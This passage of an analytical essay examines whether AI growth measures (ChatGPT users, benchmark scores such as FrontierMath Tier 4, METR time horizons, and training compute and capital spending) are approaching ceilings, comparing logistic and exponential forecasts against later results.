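In most of the cases so far, forecasters had to estimate the ceiling from the growth. Two AI measures have known upper bounds. AI cannot have more users than there are people, and a model cannot score above 100% on a test. These bounds make both measures easier to forecast, but they don't limit how capable AI can become.

### ChatGPT's users and the people who could join them

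ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI (2025) reported over 800 million in October 2025, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. The recap's phrase "our collective 1.2B weekly users" might include users of other products, but chief executive Sam Altman said that all 1.2 billion use ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

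IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) gives the International Telecommunication Union's estimate that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online. ChatGPT reaches about 19% of them each week, or about 14% of the world's population.

The online population is itself growing. It was 15% of the world in 2005 and passed 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026). A 2009 forecast that capped an online service's users at the number of people then online would have set the ceiling at less than a third of today's online population. If 93% of the world's current population were online, as is now typical in high-income countries, that would be about 7.7 billion people.

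The share of people online can't exceed 100%, which would have helped a forecaster. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through only the 2005 and 2009 figures, gives 83% for 2026, a fairly good forecast for 17 years ahead.

The same approach works badly for ChatGPT. Its users roughly tripled each year between late 2023 and October 2025, then grew by about 50% in the following year. A logistic with a ceiling of 6.3 billion would have slowed the growth rate by at most a fifth by then, because four-fifths of the potential users had yet to join. The actual rate fell by more than half, so something other than a shortage of potential users slowed ChatGPT's growth. CTV News reports that OpenAI reached one billion users later than it had expected and faced more competition. One company's product can level off far below the online population if people choose its rivals, even while the total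 number of AI users keeps rising.

Estimating the ceiling from the user data instead of the population would have produced an even worse forecast. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*, and The Information reported in late July 2026 that it was close to one billion. A logistic curve through those two figures and the October 2025 figure of 800 million levels off at about 1.04 billion. Two months after The Information's report, OpenAI announced 1.2 billion, so the predicted plateau failed at least as quickly as many of the solar ones. However, three rounded figures are very little data, and OpenAI may have changed how it counts users.

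### Why a full market need not mean less AI

A weekly user count gives equal weight to someone who asks one question and someone whose AI agents work all day. Even if everyone online used ChatGPT, they could still use it more often, for longer tasks and with better models.

OpenAI doesn't publish a good series on use per person. The nearest substitute is traffic from developers whose software calls its models, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI put this traffic at 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and at more than 15 billion by the time ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users. Traffic grew 2.5-fold while the number of users grew by about an eighth, which shows that a count of users can be a poor guide to how much work the models do. It doesn't show that each person uses AI more, because much of the traffic comes from companies' programs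 rather than from people chatting.

AI's effects on society may follow a third path. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of these effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they don't think it is close to a ceiling. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

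Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They regard this delay as the start of the analysis, since governments might be able to make trials faster. A forecaster therefore can't treat the bottleneck as a fixed ceiling.

I think the argument is right about medicine, where antibiotics already have this problem, but it is hard to turn into a forecast.

 

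Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate how fast organisations change, so they predict a lag but not its length. ChatGPT having a billion users doesn't refute their argument, because people can use a chatbot without reorganising the institutions they work in. If they are right, slow progress in curing diseases would be weak evidence that the models had stopped improving.

### How steady improvement produces an S-curve

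AI researchers measure capability mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-curve, and item response theory offers a simple explanation. Educational testers developed the theory to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this version:

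P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

P is the expected score, C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope a controls how quickly the score rises around that point. In the original theory, P is the chance of answering one question correctly, but Epoch AI applies the formula to the average score on a whole test.

Now suppose that ability rises by a constant amount g every year, without any limit. If it equals the difficulty at date t0, the score is

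P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ag(t − t0)))

This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of ag. The score levels off even though ability keeps growing at the same rate.

The time a benchmark score takes to rise from 10% to 90% depends on the test as well as on AI progress. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML with a slope of 0.08. The rise takes about 21 points of ability on ARC-AGI and 55 on WeirdML. The ability scale is set so that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150 points. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports 166 points for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. At that pace, about 15 points a year, the rise would take 1.4 years on ARC-AGI and 3.7 years on WeirdML.

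### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4, the hardest part, and Epoch AI once warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) mentions this warning and gives a best score of about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. The scores for January and June 2026 come from two articles in The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

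| Date | Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | Original | about 5% | −2.9 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | −0.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 88% | 2.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which equals a(C − D) in item response theory. If ability grows steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line. Between June and September the log-odds rose by 1.7, faster than their average over the whole period, although the score rose by less than 10 percentage points, which looks like a plateau on an ordinary chart.

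The flattening near 100% is therefore a property of the test. A harder test confirms that Astra still had mathematics to learn. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026 and asked five models for computer-checked proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%.

Log-odds become unreliable close to the ceiling, though. The revised tier has 41 private problems, and 97.6% matches 40 correct answers. One more mistake would have lowered the log-odds from 3.7 to 3.0, and one fewer would have made them infinite. The test is clearly too easy for Astra, but we can't determine from the score how much too easy it is.

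The early scores are also not strictly comparable with the later ones. In November 2025 Epoch AI began giving models ten times as many tokens per problem, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* also reports that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. That access can't explain most of the rise, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% without it.

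Even so, knowing the ceiling would have made a useful forecast possible. Extending a straight line in log-odds through the July and January scores gives about 84% for September 2026. That is too low, perhaps partly because the revision made the test fairer, but the forecast uses only scores from a time when no model had solved even a third of the problems.

### Paid work is further from its ceiling

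The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which judges find the AI's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

The log-odds of the best score rose from −3.7 to −0.4, so the index is still below its midpoint and has plenty of room to measure further progress. Astra had almost finished Tier 4 but failed about four in five freelance projects in the same autumn, which shows how little a saturated test reveals about other work.

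Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Astra's results fit that view, but a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months suggests AI is also improving quickly at open-ended work. The index's practical ceiling may be somewhat below 100%, because judges probably wouldn't always rate a second professional's work as good as the first's.

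### Errors that lower the ceiling

A test's practical ceiling is below 100% if some of its official answers are wrong. Suppose that a fraction e of the answers are wrong and that a model never matches them. Its expected score is then

P = (1 − e) / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on one question in ten, scores level off at 90%, however able the models become. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% would calculate log-odds that stop rising at 2.2, and might conclude that ability had stalled.

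Epoch AI found faults in 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score would have been 62%. The actual ceiling was probably higher, since a badly worded problem can still have the right official answer. In January 2026 Epoch AI discovered that its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to one problem, and raised the scores of five models or model settings. It also found a mistake in the wording of a public problem, which several models had been answering correctly as written.

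Such errors are hard to notice while models fail most of the test. According to henry, OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used two AI models to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. When scores stall below 100%, it therefore makes sense to examine the questions that every leading model gets wrong before drawing conclusions about AI.

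### Joining tests into one scale

Since each benchmark covers only a limited range of ability, evaluators need several to follow progress over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They jointly estimated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best fit the scores.

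The method depends on models tested on more than one benchmark. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder. A newer model tested only on harder benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale as an older one tested only on easy benchmarks. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so evaluators have to choose them. Epoch AI's current version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

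Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that this scale has no maximum. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability rose by about 0.55 a year in their original units (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and they also used the scale to look for an acceleration. They gave their method no dates, so it did not require ability to follow a straight line over time.

But the method assumes that scores are a logistic function of ability, and that assumption determines which differences in ability count as equal. A different S-curve might keep the models in the same order but change the gaps between them, which could bend a straight trend. The scale is therefore better evidence that newer models are ahead than that they are improving at a constant rate.

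It also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false but find that one number still predicts most scores fairly well. It can hide differences between areas, though. In Lee's figures, Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower in software engineering (164 to 167).

Scores depend on how evaluators run the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one set of supporting software and 62.7% with the standard set. An analyst who mixed results from the two setups could mistake a change of software for a jump in ability.

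The scale also has a practical limit, even though it has no maximum. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are poor measures of ability. If new models score near the top of most available tests, evaluators can't place them accurately until someone writes harder ones. Time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, likewise has no maximum, but measuring it requires long enough tasks.

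## METR's time horizon: the dispute over an AI S-curve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 as a measure that, unlike a benchmark score, isn't capped at 100%. It found that the time horizon had grown exponentially since 2019. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the inflection point had already passed. Results from newer models have since provided a test of both claims.

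### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the work and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It relies on estimates for the rest. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the equation in an article on its modelling assumptions:

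p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that a human finishes in time t, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

This logistic curve describes one model's results across tasks of different lengths, and fitting it requires no assumption about how horizons change from year to year. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

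Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because most uses of software need far more reliability. Under the formula, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter than the 50% horizon h. But if β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two double at the same rate. METR found that a single shared β predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate β for each model. The choice of success rate therefore matters a lot for what a model can be trusted to do, but probably less for the shape of the trend.

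Kwa and colleagues at METR (2025) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date. On this fit, the horizon doubles about every seven months. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted much worse. METR also rejects a logistic trend, arguing that growth hasn't slowed and that small changes in early data give very different ceilings.

The estimated doubling time is shorter when the trend starts later. After revising its task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) still got 196 days for the trend since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

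### Growth as a product of S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic (sigmoid) curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models that were state of the art when released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. METR had measured horizons of 94 minutes for a model released in April 2025 and 109 minutes for one released in July. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so the ceiling must be somewhere near 200 minutes. Refitting the curve with the inflection point fixed at 6 June gives a ceiling of about 210 minutes (3.5 hours).

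Their second model splits progress into two parts:

h = γ1 · B(d) · (1 + γ2 · R(d))

B is the capability of the base model and R is the contribution of reasoning, meaning training a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Both are sigmoids in the release date d, and R counts only for reasoning models. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning needs a strong base model. In their account, progress in base models slowed as scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then sustained overall growth. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, the latter four months after the paper appeared.

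They also prove a theorem about an idealised version, in which k sigmoids have inflections spaced α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and α is at least 2

Before the first inflection, every factor is growing exponentially at rate 1, so the product grows at rate k. Each factor stops contributing once it saturates. Between the first and last inflections, f is roughly

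exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and its growth rate is about k − x/α, which falls steadily towards zero. After the last inflection f stays between 1/4 and 1. With three factors spaced four units apart, the growth rate starts near 3. It is about 2 halfway between the first and second inflections, about 1 halfway between the second and third, and close to 0 soon after the third. On a noisy log chart, someone could easily mistake the early part of this for a straight line.

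In the idealised product, percentage growth can only fall. In the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, it can rise for a while before it falls, because the reasoning term adds 1 to R, and R can start out small relative to the 1 and grow to exceed it.

The theorem's plateau occurs only if there is a last factor. Transistor density kept rising as new techniques arrived. Ge and colleagues accept this and say the trend's future depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, which they leave to others to judge.

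They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. In the ICML 2026 conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, they repeat this and call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Some of their other wording is stronger. In the original abstract they say that the data does not support exponential growth, and in the conclusion they describe progress as plateauing or possibly linear.

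### Why the sigmoid had the smaller error

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The gap isn't decisive, because Ge and colleagues measured the errors in untransformed horizons, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons.

On the untransformed scale, the longest horizons dominate the squared error. METR's figures were 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. Missing the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max figure by 10% adds ten times as much squared error as doubling the GPT-4 figure. In logarithms, the GPT-4 error would count about fifty times as much as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error. The sigmoid, which has a ceiling of about 210 minutes, gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than 30 seconds. This is too low by a factor of more than ten but adds less than 2 to the mean squared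 error.

The choice of scale also affects where a fit puts the inflection. From February to November 2025, the best horizon rose roughly linearly from 56 to 173 minutes. The middle of a logistic is nearly straight, so a fit in minutes puts the inflection near the middle of that period. A fit in logarithms depends on percentage growth, which on a logistic has fallen to half its initial rate by the midpoint. But METR's horizons were growing faster than before, doubling about every 165 days over those months, compared with every 211 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that scored 56 minutes. There is therefore no reason for a fit in logarithms to put the inflection in the past. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, and found an inflection far in the future.

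A logistic also has three parameters to an exponential's two, and with a very high ceiling it is almost an exponential. If both are fitted and scored on the same scale, the logistic will almost always fit at least as well. The two-part model has six parameters for 15 horizons. It puts the inflection that matters most for future growth in June 2026, while another model in the same paper, fitted to the same AI systems, puts it in June 2025.

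Another result from Ge and colleagues shows that these errors are weak evidence about the curves. When they replaced both sigmoids in the two-part model with exponentials, the error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. Yet this model reduces to METR's curve when the reasoning term is close to zero, so it should have been able to fit about as well. It did badly largely because they fitted it to the AI models' successes and failures on tasks, rather than to the horizons used for scoring. They acknowledge that comparing the errors isn't fair.

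All these errors are also in-sample, meaning each curve was scored on the data used to fit it. METR had already published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, which could have served as a check. It was 289 minutes on the old suite, well above the sigmoid's ceiling. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this estimate didn't refute the sigmoid, but including it in the fit would probably have moved the inflection later.

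### Both forecasts against later models

The next table compares the sigmoid with three exponentials that start from GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes on its revised suite.

| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 3.1 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | 6.8 hours | 15 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | 9.4 hours | 30 hours |
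| Doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) | 15 hours | 84 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The figure for Astra is less certain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a horizon of about a work week and gives no interval.

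The sigmoid was much too low, though Opus 4.6 alone doesn't quite rule it out. METR's revised suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage would put it at 5.4 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Astra's horizon is about seven times that adjusted ceiling. Astral Codex Ten lists the sigmoid first among S-curves that people saw too early, ahead of the solar projections.

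The two-part model is harder to score, because its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. By then the original trend, continued from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would have reached around six hours. Both sigmoids were at or past their midpoints, so each could at most double. Together they could at most quadruple the time horizon, which puts the ceiling below about 24 hours. Astra's time horizon is above that too. But allowing for the change of task suite could raise the ceiling to nearly 40 hours, so the two-part model looks too low but hasn't failed as clearly as the single sigmoid.

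METR's seven-month trend was also too low, though its forecast fell inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The faster trend since 2023 was more accurate. All three exponentials come from the same organisation's data, yet after thirteen months the highest forecast is more than five times the lowest. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that exponential forecasts are fragile, though their sigmoid missed the later horizons by a larger factor than any of the three exponentials did.

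### When the tasks run out

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show where its ability ended, so the interval around its estimate extends much further above the estimate than below it. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

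With so few long tasks, ordinary choices in the analysis make a large difference. METR recalculated the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 in several ways. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts it to about seven hours. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success cuts it to nine, even though that improves the model's record. This is because Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and lengthens the estimated horizon. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a quarter.

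Errors in the human times probably inflate the horizons too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The listed lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, and correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. Most of these alternative estimates fall within the published interval.

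Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, about the level Claude Mythos Preview had just reached. Near this limit, the suite's estimates have wider and wider uncertainty intervals, rather than levelling off like scores on a benchmark near its maximum. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

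METR responded with longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal reports that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had described the same pace and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from whether their attempts succeed, took up a sizable share of compute spending. That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

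Progress looks less impressive on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier.

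OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides a rare time series of AI performance on real work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these figures into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which implies a doubling time of about five months. This is a rough estimate based on two ranges of task length, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

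In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares 80% horizons and finds a larger gap. He puts them at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Some gap is expected, because METR's human testers had little background on each task and an expert could often finish much faster. Naam also argues that the gap is widening. His evidence is a good reason not to equate a 40-hour horizon with a week of an employee's work, but it isn't evidence of a plateau, because OpenAI's success rates were still rising quickly.

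### Testing for acceleration

If AI progress followed a single logistic curve, its slope on a log axis would only fall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: Epoch AI's combined capability scale, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems.

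Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, compared their predictions with the results for all later AI models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the next six months. This test is fairer than the in-sample comparison in Ge and colleagues' paper because an extra parameter helps only if it improves the forecast.

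Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across the measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers' recent training hasn't focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

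These results are strong evidence against a single logistic that was already slowing, but weaker evidence against Ge and colleagues' two-part model. Both studies treat reasoning as a separate source of growth, and we would expect growth to accelerate while a new source is taking off. Epoch AI also did not test S-curves. Its slowest-growing candidate was a straight line, and it constrained the curved candidates so they could not bend downwards. The pairs of straight lines could have detected a slowdown that had already happened, but none of the candidates could forecast a ceiling.

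Epoch AI adds that the three faster measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The acceleration may not extend to other work.

### How long a trend should last

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to people who answer every AI forecast by saying that all exponentials become sigmoids. He agrees they do, but says this gives no reason to expect the bend now. He thinks the best way to predict the bend is to understand what drives the trend. For people who don't understand that, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has lasted. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, so his default forecast is that the trend will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

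The 22% follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted a years and will last T in total, the fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend has at least s years left if a/T is no more than a/(a + s), so

P(at least s more years) = a / (a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, the chance of continuing is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. The chance of continuing falls to one half at s = 7.

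In Bayesian terms, this requires a prior proportional to 1/T, which gives a lifespan of 5 to 10 years the same weight as one of 50 to 100 and produces a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Alexander chose the Pareto form, though he admits he doesn't know what it would mean for AI. The forecast depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 1, the median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite. If the rule is meant to give the mean, the exponent must be 2, and the chance of an end within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

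The starting date matters just as much. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed. If that was when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, as Epoch AI's results suggest, the trend was less than two years old when he wrote, and the chance of it ending within two more years was over 50%. But the rule gives the chance of any change, including a further acceleration, so neither figure is the probability of a plateau.

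We are also probably not looking at the trend at a random moment. People started arguing about this chart because horizons had become long enough to matter, and they might not have noticed a trend that stopped at two minutes. Past technologies don't clearly support the prior either. The periods of progress that AI Impacts collected lasted 20 years on average. If trends ended at random with that average length, a trend of any age would have about a 10% chance of ending within two years.

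The rule works better as a reply to people who cite S-curves without saying when the curve will bend. Ge and colleagues gave a mechanism and a date, so the better objection to them is that the date was wrong. Alexander would also drop the rule where people understand what drives progress, and one of his examples is how data centres work and what they cost to build.

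## Training compute: limits set by money, power and chips

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Developers' budgets cannot grow this fast forever, so the growth will have to slow. The same is true of almost any exponential, and it does not show when the slowdown will come or whether a plateau will follow.

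### What the growth consists of

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the number of operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. On a log scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth.

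Developers have spent more partly by training for longer. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year, but it has a natural limit. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a fixed date and trains it for L years. A longer run does more operations but has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the run's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) is proportional to

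L × exp(−gL)

This is greatest when L is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which makes g about 1.4 and the best run length 8.6 months. It expects the longest runs to reach roughly this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. Slower improvement in chips and algorithms would raise the limit and make longer runs worthwhile again.

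The fivefold trend is less certain for the most recent models because developers publish little about them. The largest run that Epoch AI could identify by mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest run can also stop growing for reasons unrelated to the total supply of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would probably have occupied half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

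A company's total compute is easier to track. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this added capacity and better chips together increased OpenAI's compute about fourfold a year.

### Capital

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own much of the hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole of 2026 add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*).

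The cash to pay for this has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI fitted exponentials to the accounts of these four companies and Oracle, and found that capital spending grew by 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. On these trends, capital spending overtook operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. According to Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash in that quarter than their operations brought in.

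After the crossing, companies must borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep raising their spending. So far they have been able to borrow, and the same five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

AI developers have borrowed too, with help from their suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. The chip designer Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt for the chips. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on an unguaranteed junior portion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information called capital the main bottleneck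 in May 2026, but it was introducing a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies, which may find borrowing harder.

Analysts expect spending to level off soon. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. The official solar projections had a similar shape. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

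### Chips, electricity and data

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million NVIDIA H100s. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

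Memory is probably the tightest part of the compute supply. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis forecasts a memory shortage worse than any problem with processors or power, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips, and Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports that Samsung expects the shortage to get worse in 2027. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to higher memory prices, so part of the growth in spending buys no extra compute. Supply can still jump, as it did when the total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

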